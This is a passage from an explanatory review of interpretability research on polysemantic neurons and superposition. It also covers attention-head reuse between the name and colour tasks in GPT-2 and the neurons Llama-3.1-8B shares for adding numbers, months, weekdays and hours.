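A network also might not represent features as directions. Suppose it has to memorise 1,000 unrelated names with ten neurons, each either on or off. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns, so every name can have its own, and each neuron will be on for roughly 500 names that have nothing in common. No neuron or direction stands for a property of the names. Adding the patterns of two names doesn't represent both names either, since the sum may contain values that no neuron can take.

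Whether this differs from superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If each name is a feature, the network has 1,000 features in ten dimensions, although they can't be active together. If only shared properties count, it has no features. Extreme versions of such codes need implausibly precise weights, so training probably doesn't produce them, but a network that has to memorise a lot of patternless data could conceivably learn something similar.

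Some evidence suggests that directions are an incomplete description of real language models. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) studied steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to push its output towards some behaviour. Hewitt found a vector that steered for a different task at each of four strengths, one of them writing with negative sentiment. If a direction stood for one feature, adding more of it should produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered for their own task, but whose sum steered for an unrelated third.

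Hewitt searched for these vectors with an optimisation procedure, so the experiments show that a model can respond to a direction this way, but not that it does so on ordinary text. Hewitt doesn't accept that vectors found by other methods are any more natural, but grants that some directions may be truly linear. Non-linear representation is still only a possible explanation of polysemantic neurons.

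### Collisions left over from random initialisation

Features can also end up on the same neuron by accident. Networks start training with random weights, so each feature begins with slightly stronger connections to some neurons than to others. If training concentrates each feature on few neurons, a feature tends to end up on the neuron with the strongest initial connection to it, and this may be the same neuron for two features. Lecomte and colleagues call the result incidental polysemanticity. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, credit them with showing that polysemanticity can arise without any pressure on capacity.

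A simplified version of the toy model, with more neurons than features, shows how this could happen. Drop the bias, let only one feature be active at a time, with value 1, and add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Ignoring the other features for the moment, gradient descent changes the size of feature $i$'s weight on neuron $k$ at the rate

$$\frac{d|w_{ik}|}{dt}=4\,(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,|w_{ik}|-\lambda .$$

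The first term is proportional to the weight, so it increases large weights faster than small ones, while the penalty reduces every weight at the same rate. As $\lVert w_i\rVert$ approaches 1, the first term shrinks, and the smaller weights decline to zero. The largest weight remains nonzero if the penalty is small enough for at least one weight to grow.

With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, two given features have the same winning neuron with probability $1/m$, so one should expect about $n(n-1)/2m$ colliding pairs. Not all of them last. If both features have positive weights on the neuron, or both have negative ones, each produces a false reading of the other and training pushes them apart. If the signs are opposite, the false reading is negative, the ReLU removes it, and training has no error to correct. About half the pairs should have opposite signs, which leaves

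$$\frac{n(n-1)}{4m}$$

pairs. For 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons this is about 25, although there are ten neurons for every feature. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of collisions. The exact count in a real network would depend on the details of training.

The two features in such a pair have overlapping directions, and a decoder can recover both, so the pair satisfies the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues use. But the network represents no more features than it has dimensions, and most of its neurons are idle. The features therefore don't share neurons for lack of room to separate them, which is the usual explanation.

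### Shared words and shared meanings

A neuron may also look polysemantic because researchers have counted one feature as two. For example, a neuron that detects the word "bank" may fire in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers, so it seems to have two unrelated meanings.

To measure how common this is, Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 nouns and verbs with clearly different senses from a corpus in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They formed four kinds of sentence pair: same word with the same meaning, same word with different meanings, different words with the same meaning, and different words with different meanings. They then compared the MLP activations at the chosen words, mainly by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If $M$ is the average similarity for each kind of pair, the ratio they report is

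$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{M_{\text{same word only}}-M_{\text{same meaning only}}}{M_{\text{same both}}-M_{\text{different both}}} .$$

A positive ratio means that sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. The ratio was positive in all nine models tested, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms, giving a ratio of 0.45. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

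Some of this overlap is already in the input, because both uses of "bank" enter the network as the same list of numbers. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the input doesn't fully explain the effect, since the ratio is 0.71 for GPT-2's raw input encodings and slightly higher in its first layer. But the ratio is below 0.71 in every later layer of GPT-2, and in BERT and ELECTRA it is below the input's ratio even in the first layer. This looks more like a network that starts from the word and gradually determines its meaning. On either reading, the overlap isn't evidence that the network has compressed two concepts into too little space.

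Any measure that attributes every overlap to superposition will therefore overestimate it, though it's unclear by how much. In a dataset consisting entirely of ambiguous words, about 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic by standard scores shared a word. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the scores for GPT-2, only 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons, averaged across layers, lost the label. They describe this as a conservative lower bound because they corrected for only the 50 strongest detectors of each word.

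The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, with few active at a time. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the autoencoder features active on these words failed to distinguish their senses. Quadrupling the number of features in GPT-2's autoencoder barely changed this, which is hard to explain if the senses shared a feature only for lack of room. One feature responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". Ait Hou and Hwa treat it as encoding word form, but it was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, which seems far too often for a detector of particular words.

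Their ablation results are less convincing. They removed neurons that distinguished one sense of a word and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. For the first sense, perplexity rose by 0.55 on sentences using that sense and hardly changed on the others. But removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.64, so the effect is no larger than what random removal can cause. The rise of 2.62 for the second sense is more persuasive.

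### Measurements of how clean neurons are

All these alternatives assume that many neurons respond to unrelated features, which several researchers also questioned in the autumn of 2026. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative would still be polysemantic, even though each of its poles has one main job.

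Cammarata recalls a much lower figure from a 2023 project at OpenAI, which found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and the tools have both changed since then, so the comparison doesn't show that neurons themselves have become 50 times more interpretable.

Cammarata's results on image models are more direct evidence about superposition. After architectural improvements to InceptionV1, with no change to its size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a shortage of neurons caused polysemanticity, the smaller versions' neurons should also have mixed unrelated things more, but they did not.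 This is good evidence against superposition in those networks, if one accepts Cammarata's judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. This finding concerns a neuron's output rather than the inputs that activate it. The paper describes a neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, so whatever makes the neuron fire, it can only add or subtract some amount of that vector. A neuron could respond to dozens of unrelated inputs and still fit this finding, as long as its vector carries one concept at a time. The result is therefore compatible with widespread polysemanticity, and is better understood as a reason to care less about it.

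In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced what drives each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and what later parts of the network do with its output, then grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy against random text. This shows that the descriptions are informative, but not that the neurons are monosemantic, because a short description such as "French text or dates" could also predict a polysemantic neuron's activity.

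These estimates rely mostly on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this by showing that the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent when they zeroed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in its expert neurons, which are divided into groups that switch on for different tokens. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. The largest Gemma 3 model had to keep 21.5 per cent of its neurons on each token, or about 286,000, while the smallest had to keep 14,000. Weak activations therefore seem harder to ignore in some models than in the one Tigges and colleagues studied. The reply doesn't test the 90 per cent figure, but inneratom-ai plans to do so in a separate labelling study.

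Independent work supports studying neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, superposition can't be the main reason MLP neurons are polysemantic, no matter how many of them are.

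Other researchers doubt that much has changed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. His estimate is compatible with the 90 per cent figure, because one can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

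### Judging whether features are unrelated

The percentage of clean neurons depends on what the person counting regards as one thing, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron in Qwen3-32B responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Setting a higher threshold removes the weaker responses and makes the neuron look cleaner. Some of its apparently unrelated responses occurred where the next word was "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

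Knowing how a neuron developed can also change whether we consider it polysemantic. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this gradual spread to related features recursive generalization, and believes it explains most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity. Each step is reasonable, but a long enough series of such steps could connect almost any two features, so the explanation needs some limit on how far a neuron can spread before its first and last responses count as unrelated.

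The cat-and-car neuron raises the same difficulty. Cammarata now attributes its responses to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common. A researcher could test this by showing the network V shapes that belong to neither, and cats and cars from angles that hide the V. If the neuron responded to the V shapes but not to the cats and cars without them, it would have one feature that people had mistaken for two. No comparable test settles whether the neuron that promotes "John" for both the Gospel and the password-cracking program is polysemantic. Its inputs have little in common except the answer, so it is polysemantic if judged by the topics it responds to but not by what the network uses it for.

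## Attention heads shared by two tasks in GPT-2

Attention heads can be as hard to classify as neurons, since one head can matter for tasks that look different. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared the heads that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, uses to choose a name with those it uses to choose a colour. Most of the heads were the same, and there is good evidence that they do the same job in both tasks.

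The name task is to continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object. In the colour task, the prompt starts with a solved question about other objects, to show that the answer should be a colour. It then lists "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and ends with the question "What color is the pencil?" The two tasks have different grammar and vocabulary, but in both the model has to copy one item from a short list.

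### The circuit for names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 Small, the smallest of four versions, does the name task. They used path patching, a form of patching in which the change reaches only one chosen later part of the network. The replacement activations came from sentences with three different names, so that no name was repeated. Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that directly affect the model's output, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on backwards. They arrived at a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, which works in three main steps:

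1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads provide the same information by attending to the word after the first "John".
2. At the last word, "to", inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and send a signal that makes the next heads attend less to John.
3. Mover heads, also at the last word, attend to the remaining name, Mary, and raise its score as the next word.

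The copying step has the most direct support. Wang and colleagues calculated what each mover head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The evidence for the inhibition step is that patching the inhibition heads shifted the mover heads' attention towards John. The inhibition heads' signal contains both the name to avoid and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

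The circuit alone reproduced 87 per cent of the full model's margin between the two names. It also includes negative mover heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup heads that copy the name if the usual mover heads stop working.

In this task, the induction heads provide a pointer to the first "John" instead of copying the word after it, as they usually would. The two uses share only the step of finding the earlier occurrence. Even in this standard example, then, whether the heads are reused for the same operation depends on how one describes that operation.

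### The circuit for colours

GPT-2 Small does poorly on the colour task, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They first checked that it does the name task with the same kinds of heads as GPT-2 Small. GPT-2 Medium has one important negative mover head, which attends to the repeated name and so helps the model avoid that name.

On colour prompts, duplicate-token and induction heads again detect the repeated word, here "pencil". Content-gatherer heads then take the place of the inhibition heads used in the name task. From the end of the prompt, they attend to "pencil" in the question and pass the mover heads information about which item to select. The mover heads then attend to "blue" and copy it. Repetition therefore marks the item to select, whereas in the name task it marks the name to avoid.

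To test the content-gatherer heads, the researchers stopped them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about the same as guessing randomly among three colours. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9 per cent.

### Counting the shared heads

At each stage of path patching, Merullo and colleagues ranked the heads by importance and kept the top 2 per cent. They chose this threshold because it was the smallest that included the heads they had identified in both circuits. The two circuits had 25 heads in common. Only the name circuit had the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and only the colour circuit had the three content-gatherer heads, so the overlap was

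$$\frac{25}{25+4+3}=\frac{25}{32}\approx 78\%.$$

The shared heads make up 86 per cent of the name circuit and 89 per cent of the colour circuit. A different threshold would change these figures, and the researchers say they have no exact way to measure overlap. But random sets of 29 and 28 heads would share only about two, so the overlap is not due to chance.

Comparisons with two other tasks are more informative. In one, the model had to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1732 by giving a later year. In the other, it had to name a country's capital. Of the 18 components in the years circuit, four were also in the colour circuit and three in the name circuit. Of the 16 components in the capitals circuit, four were in both the colour and name circuits, and all four were mover heads. The years and capitals circuits rely heavily on MLP blocks, which the name and colour circuits leave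 out because the researchers patched only attention heads.

Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task partly because they had noticed that its solution resembled the name circuit, so the 78 per cent is not an estimate for two arbitrary tasks. Li and Subramani also object that two tasks can share components without sharing an algorithm, since circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap heavily.

### Repairing the colour circuit

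GPT-2 Medium always answers the colour question with one of the three listed colours, but it is right only about half the time. The inhibition heads are active, but they attend to the right colour as well as the wrong ones, and to the answer to the solved question. The negative mover head mostly attends to the first word of the prompt, which usually means a head is doing nothing.

Merullo and colleagues therefore forced all four heads to attend to the two wrong colours. For the pencil question, for example, each head split its attention equally between "black" and "yellow". Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and no answer that had been right became wrong. Adjusting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5 per cent, and adjusting only the negative mover head gave 78.1 per cent.

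The higher accuracy is not very surprising, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers should help. The inhibition heads' direct effect on the output, however, is too small to explain the improvement, so they must work mainly through other heads. In the name circuit, they make the mover heads attend less to the wrong item. They did the same here, where the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 per cent on average and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

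This shows that the connection between inhibition and mover heads also works on colour prompts, but not that GPT-2 Medium normally uses it to solve the colour task. The four adjusted heads are not among the 25 shared ones. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model identifies which object the question is about too late for the inhibition heads to use the information.

### Why this is reuse

The case for reuse is strongest for the mover heads. In both tasks, the more a mover head attends to a word, the more it raises that word's score. The heads do the same thing with names and colours, which are just the items the prompts happen to list. A researcher who recorded only which words the heads respond to might miss this shared function and call them polysemantic. But if the heads combined two unrelated functions, we would have no reason to expect the name circuit to predict how they respond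 to colours.

The explanation also differs from superposition. The name and colour tasks share mover heads because both include a copying step, which would be a reason to share them even in a network with plenty of spare heads.

A follow-up study, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), found that the inhibition signal isn't specific to names either. It traced the signal in GPT-2 Small to single directions in the inhibition heads' output. Moving the output one way along such a direction made a mover head attend less to the first name, and moving it the other way had the same effect on the second, whichever names these were, so the signal carries a position. The same mechanism helps the model recall an item from a list, and recall gets worse when many items have to share the few dimensions available for positions. Adjusting the mechanism often improved accuracy on that task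 by over 20 per cent.

### Larger versions of GPT-2

The overlap looks much weaker in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task and found that the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. The analysis was preliminary and did not cover the earlier heads that detect duplicates. The comparison is also stricter in a larger model, because ten heads are a smaller fraction of the total.

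Even so, several heads kept their function. Four of the top ten name heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads on colour prompts, and a fifth acted as a negative mover head, although none of them was among the most important heads for that task. GPT-2 XL may well use the same algorithm for both tasks without component reuse, relying on different heads for each.

### Variants of the name task

If the name circuit only removes repeated names, it should fail when both names appear twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* by adding "Mary was happy" before the clause about John. GPT-2 Small still ranked Mary above John about 89 per cent of the time.

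The original circuit did better alone than the full model, with a margin of 2.7 between the names against the model's 2.1. When the prompt mentioned Mary a third time, the margins were 3.2 and 1.2. This advantage was an artefact of the test. Wang and colleagues had found the circuit on prompts that repeated only John, so it had no connections from a second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads. Because the test ablated everything outside the circuit, these heads could not detect Mary's repetition, and John was the only name left to suppress.

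Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits that the model actually uses on these prompts. They kept all 26 heads and the original 110 connections, and added 10 connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. The connections therefore overlap by 92 per cent for the first variant and 85 per cent for the second, but the overlap was bound to be high because they built the new circuits by extending the old one. They found stronger evidence of reuse with path patching, which showed that the same heads were important and revealed no major new mover heads. But these are variants of one task, so they provide less evidence of reuse between tasks than the colour experiment does.

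### Sequences of numbers, words and months

Continuing "1 2 3", "one two three" and "January February March" all require finding the next member of a sequence. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, searched GPT-2 Small for a circuit for each task. They removed heads and MLP blocks as long as the remaining circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's margin between the right answer and the previous member. They then tested these circuits and the name circuit on all three tasks. The table gives each circuit's margin as a percentage of the full model's.

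| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81 | 48 | 114 |
| Number words | 87 | 81 | 104 |
| Months | 44 | 32 | 80 |
| Names | −7 | −16 | −9 |

The number-word circuit works for all three sequence tasks, while the months circuit does much worse on the other two. The name circuit includes every MLP block but fails on all three, so these tasks must need attention heads that it lacks.

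Some of those heads have recognisable functions. When a prompt contained months in order and numerals out of order, head 4 in layer 4 linked the months to one another but did not link the numerals. Head 1 in layer 9 raises the score of the next number, such as "79" after "78". It did this for 87 per cent of numerals and 91 per cent of number words, compared with about 3 per cent for an average head. Given a month, however, it tends to raise the score of an ordinal, such as "third" for "February". If the head's operation is to find the next position in a sequence, it does the same thing in every task, but another component has to turn that position into "March".

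Lan and colleagues think the MLP block in layer 9 is mainly responsible for finding the next member. Ablating it reduced performance by more than 90 per cent on every task. This is limited evidence of reuse, because the block contains thousands of neurons and each task could depend on different ones.

Lan and colleagues distinguish this kind of sharing from the kind that occurs when a network has more features than neurons, but a single head can show both. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that map a number, day, month or letter to the next one in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They also found features in the inputs to these heads that are shared by tokens such as "2", "32" and "February", which suggests that the heads use a common representation of position. They call the heads polysemantic because they also perform other tasks.

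### Shared heads in later studies

Later studies have found heads that different tasks share but that produce different outputs in each task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, describe a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes words like "cities" when the model has to name a capital and "companies" when it has to name a product's maker. One could describe the head's operation in both tasks as naming the type of answer, but its outputs are not interchangeable. Patching in the heads' activations from the same task in a different prompt format improved accuracy, while activations from a related task did not have the same effect.

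Conversely, a low overlap between two circuits doesn't rule out a shared algorithm. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compares two operations that associate objects with boxes, describing a box's contents and putting something into a box. In one group of heads, the circuits for these operations had little overlap, but patching the group's activations from one circuit into the other showed that the heads served a similar function. This resembles the situation in GPT-2 XL.

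In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) cite the GPT-2 studies as demonstrations of reuse, but still test whether heads chosen on artificial prompts matter for ordinary language. They selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts made of repeated letters, then ablated them while the model identified which of two claims was supported by more reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they ablated random sets of heads from the same layers. The heads clearly matter in both settings, but this could be physical overlap rather than reuse.

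## The same 28 neurons adding numbers, months, weekdays and hours

GPT-2 shares whole attention heads between names and colours, but tasks can also share individual neurons. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied four tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. One was ordinary addition, with prompts like "6+8=". In the others, the model had to work out which month, weekday or hour comes a given number of steps after another. They found 28 neurons in a single MLP block that matter for all four tasks.

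### From June to February by way of 14

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) showed that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent months and weekdays as points on circles in activation space. Llama-3.1-8B's errors suggest that it doesn't find the month eight months after June by moving eight steps round such a circle. It answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55 per cent when the answer fell in a later one. If it were moving round a circle, the step from December to January should be no harder than any other.

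Feucht and colleagues found that the model instead treats June as 6 and computes 8 + 6 = 14. It turns 14 into February, the second month (14 − 12 = 2), only in later layers.

To locate the addition, they used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the residual stream where patching only along those directions changes the answer in a predicted way. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, they could swap the starting month and the number of months separately. Just after the block, swapping the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, but they could now swap the answer. This suggests that the block combines the two inputs.

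Patching between tasks showed that the model represents the result as a number. When the researchers patched the result of "6+8=" into month questions, the model answered February about as reliably as it answers ordinary month questions. Patching from "six months after August" into a sum made it output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers even though the answer to both is March, which would be impossible if the result were stored as one of 12 positions on a circle.

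The model often added correctly even when it got the month wrong. For questions like "twenty months after October", patching the model's activations into a sum produced the right total (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases. Many of the errors therefore seem to arise when the model converts the total to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

### Why one period is not enough

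The model represents the total as a position on several circles at once. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ has the angle

$$\theta_T(n)=360^\circ\times\frac{n}{T},$$

so numbers that differ by a multiple of $T$ share a position. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums and recovered circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit decimal numbers. None of them is 7, 12 or 24, the lengths of the week, year and day.

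The table shows where 14 falls on each circle. Totals in the month task run from 2 to 36.

| Period | Angle of 14 | Other month totals at the same angle | Angle between neighbouring totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | every other even number | 180° |
| 5 | 288° | 4, 9, 19, 24, 29, 34 | 72° |
| 10 | 144° | 4, 24, 34 | 36° |
| 20 | 252° | 34 | 18° |
| 50 | 100.8° | none | 7.2° |
| 100 | 50.4° | none | 3.6° |

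With period 10 alone, the model could not tell 14 from 4, 24 or 34, so it could not choose between February, April, December and October. Period 50 would be enough in principle, but it puts 13, 14 and 15 so close together that a little noise could change the answer. Period 2 puts 14 opposite 13 and 15. The long periods therefore give the approximate total, and the short ones make it exact.

All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. This would explain why patching sometimes produced 114. In ordinary addition, something other than these six circles has to supply the hundreds digit.

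The circles also affect the model's answers. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 on the circles should change the answer from July to June. Interventions like this worked on average in all four tasks, although the probes had been trained only on sums. But Feucht and colleagues had to make the signal ten times its normal strength, and the method largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January".

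### How the neurons compute the total

Feucht and colleagues chose the neurons by what they add to the residual stream, not by which inputs activate them. If $d_i$ is the vector that neuron $i$ adds when active, and the columns of $R$ span the directions that carry a task's answer, the neuron's score is

$$\omega_i=\frac{\lVert R^\top d_i\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert}.$$

A score of 1 means the neuron's whole output lies in those directions. A random vector would score about 0.06 for addition, where the answer occupies 16 of the 4,096 dimensions. Of the 14,336 neurons in the block, 28 scored above 0.4 for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons in the three smaller sets are among the 28, except for one hours neuron, which the researchers ignored. The neurons missing from the month and weekday sets have longer periods, which are unnecessary for small totals.

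Each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

$$a_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h),$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Multiplication is useful because adding two angles requires products, as in $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly the starting hour with one factor and mainly the number of hours with the other. In neuron 8887, for example, one factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. Both are active for "six hours after 15:00", and the total, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1.

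The neurons produce the answer jointly. Each adds its vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, and the combined vector from all the neurons with a given period points to roughly the right angle on the circle for that period.

Two of the neurons have period 2 and so distinguish odd totals from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed just these two, the model shifted probability from the right month to its neighbours. This is strong evidence that the two neurons help the model tell odd from even, because losing that distinction should produce this kind of error.

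### Zeroing the neurons and flipping their signs

Feucht and colleagues then intervened on all 28 neurons together. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 zeroed | Signs of the 28 flipped | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 1–7 ahead | 92 | 90 | 41 | 20 | 14 |
| Weekdays, 8–14 ahead | 68 | 58 | 29 | 17 | 14 |
| Months, 1–12 ahead | 81 | 78 | 37 | 15 | 8 |
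| Months, 13–24 ahead | 65 | 71 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Hours, 1–24 ahead | 93 | 81 | 51 | 16 | 4 |
| Hours, 24–48 ahead | 69 | 52 | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 95 | 86 | 24 | 3 | 0.5 |

For the second column of figures, the researchers zeroed the other 14,308 neurons in layer 18 but left every attention head and every other MLP block working. The 86 per cent accuracy on addition therefore means that the model can largely do without the rest of this block, not that 28 neurons can add by themselves.

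The result also depends on wording. When the hours question was about the time of a flight, accuracy was 39 per cent normally, 20 per cent with only the 28 neurons kept in the layer, and 23 per cent with those 28 zeroed. For that prompt, the other neurons in the layer mattered at least as much as the 28.

Flipping the signs not only removes the neurons' contribution but also turns their combined vector on each circle by 180 degrees, so that it points to $n+T/2$ instead of $n$. If the right total is 14, the circle with period 2 now indicates an odd number, while the circle with period 20 indicates 4 or 24, so no total fits both. The drop to 3 per cent on addition shows that the rest of the model can't overcome this contradictory signal, but it doesn't show that the rest can't add.

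### The accuracy that survives zeroing

Zeroing the neurons leaves accuracy above chance on every task. Because the level of chance differs between tasks, the figures here give the percentage of the normal margin above chance that remains. It is about 25 per cent for addition. In the first cycle of the other tasks, it is 34 per cent for weekdays, 39 per cent for months and 52 per cent for hours.

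Some of this may come from other neurons in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues set the threshold of 0.4 by eye. They suspect that it excluded some neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 caused errors mainly on sums of two large numbers. Later layers may also do some of the adding, since zeroing the neurons doesn't erase the two inputs from the residual stream.

The model could also reach some answers without computing an exact total. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a particular arithmetic pattern. Several of these patterns together could narrow down the answer. The model may also have memorised easy cases, such as the month after January.

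These possibilities fit the account in Queloz and Beckmann (2026), *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, that several combinations of parallel mechanisms can each be enough for a task. But the surviving accuracy doesn't establish degeneracy, which would require a second circuit that reproduces the normal behaviour, and the 24 per cent accuracy on addition is far below normal.

An average can also hide differences between prompts. If the model still answers a quarter of the sums as confidently as before, it can compute those sums without the zeroed neurons. If its confidence falls on all the sums and it gets a quarter of them right, the remaining components carry only partial information. Comparing its confidence on each prompt before and after zeroing would help distinguish these cases.

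### Similar tasks with different neurons

Related tasks in another model seem to share far fewer neurons. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, searched one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for a separate circuit for each of seven cyclic tasks, including months, weekdays and musical notes. The circuits for a typical pair of tasks shared only 12 per cent of their combined neurons.

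They then zeroed one task's circuit while the model worked on another task, and patched in the activations those neurons had when the model worked on the circuit's own task. This restored more of the model's lost margin when both tasks called for the same shift, such as two steps forward, than when the shifts differed. The difference was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is full restoration. Activations from one task's circuit can therefore help with another task, as long as the operation is the same.

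The low overlap probably understates how much the tasks share. Desai and Pendharkar counted only cases where zeroing the first task's neurons harmed the second task. Those neurons therefore contributed to both tasks, even though the search had left most of them out of the second task's circuit. Only three of the seven circuits met the standard for sufficiency on new prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the search covered layer 14, so it didn't test the 28 neurons in layer 18.

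### Many kinds of input, one operation

Neuron 8409 in Llama-3.1-8B has period 10 and responds similarly to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00". The totals are 13, 13 and 33, so a single property, the last digit of the total, accounts for the response. Someone who listed the inputs that activate the neuron without working out the totals would find times of day, months, weekdays and sums, and might well call it polysemantic.

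One neuron that Anthropic described in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and has no such apparent property. Tigges and colleagues recommend describing neurons first by the computations they take part in, and only then by how similar their inputs are. The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions about the addition neurons.

The evidence favours describing the neurons by the operation they perform rather than by a list of topics. The researchers selected the neurons by their outputs, yet the neurons also responded periodically to the total in all four tasks. Zeroing the two odd-even neurons caused errors that fit this description and that a list of topics would not have predicted. This is therefore a case of component reuse, although each neuron performs only part of the addition.

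The evidence is weakest for weekdays. Patching worked best when the researchers counted Monday as 5, but changing the position on the circles worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, and therefore Monday as 2. Feucht and colleagues are confident that the model uses the addition neurons for weekdays, but don't claim to know how it numbers the days.

To show that one of these neurons is polysemantic, researchers would have to find that it also responds to something unrelated to the total, and that the model uses that response. If neuron 8409 were also active in Korean prose, and zeroing it there changed the predicted next word, it would be polysemantic, and the four arithmetic tasks would still reuse it. Feucht and colleagues could not have found such a response, because all their prompts called for addition.

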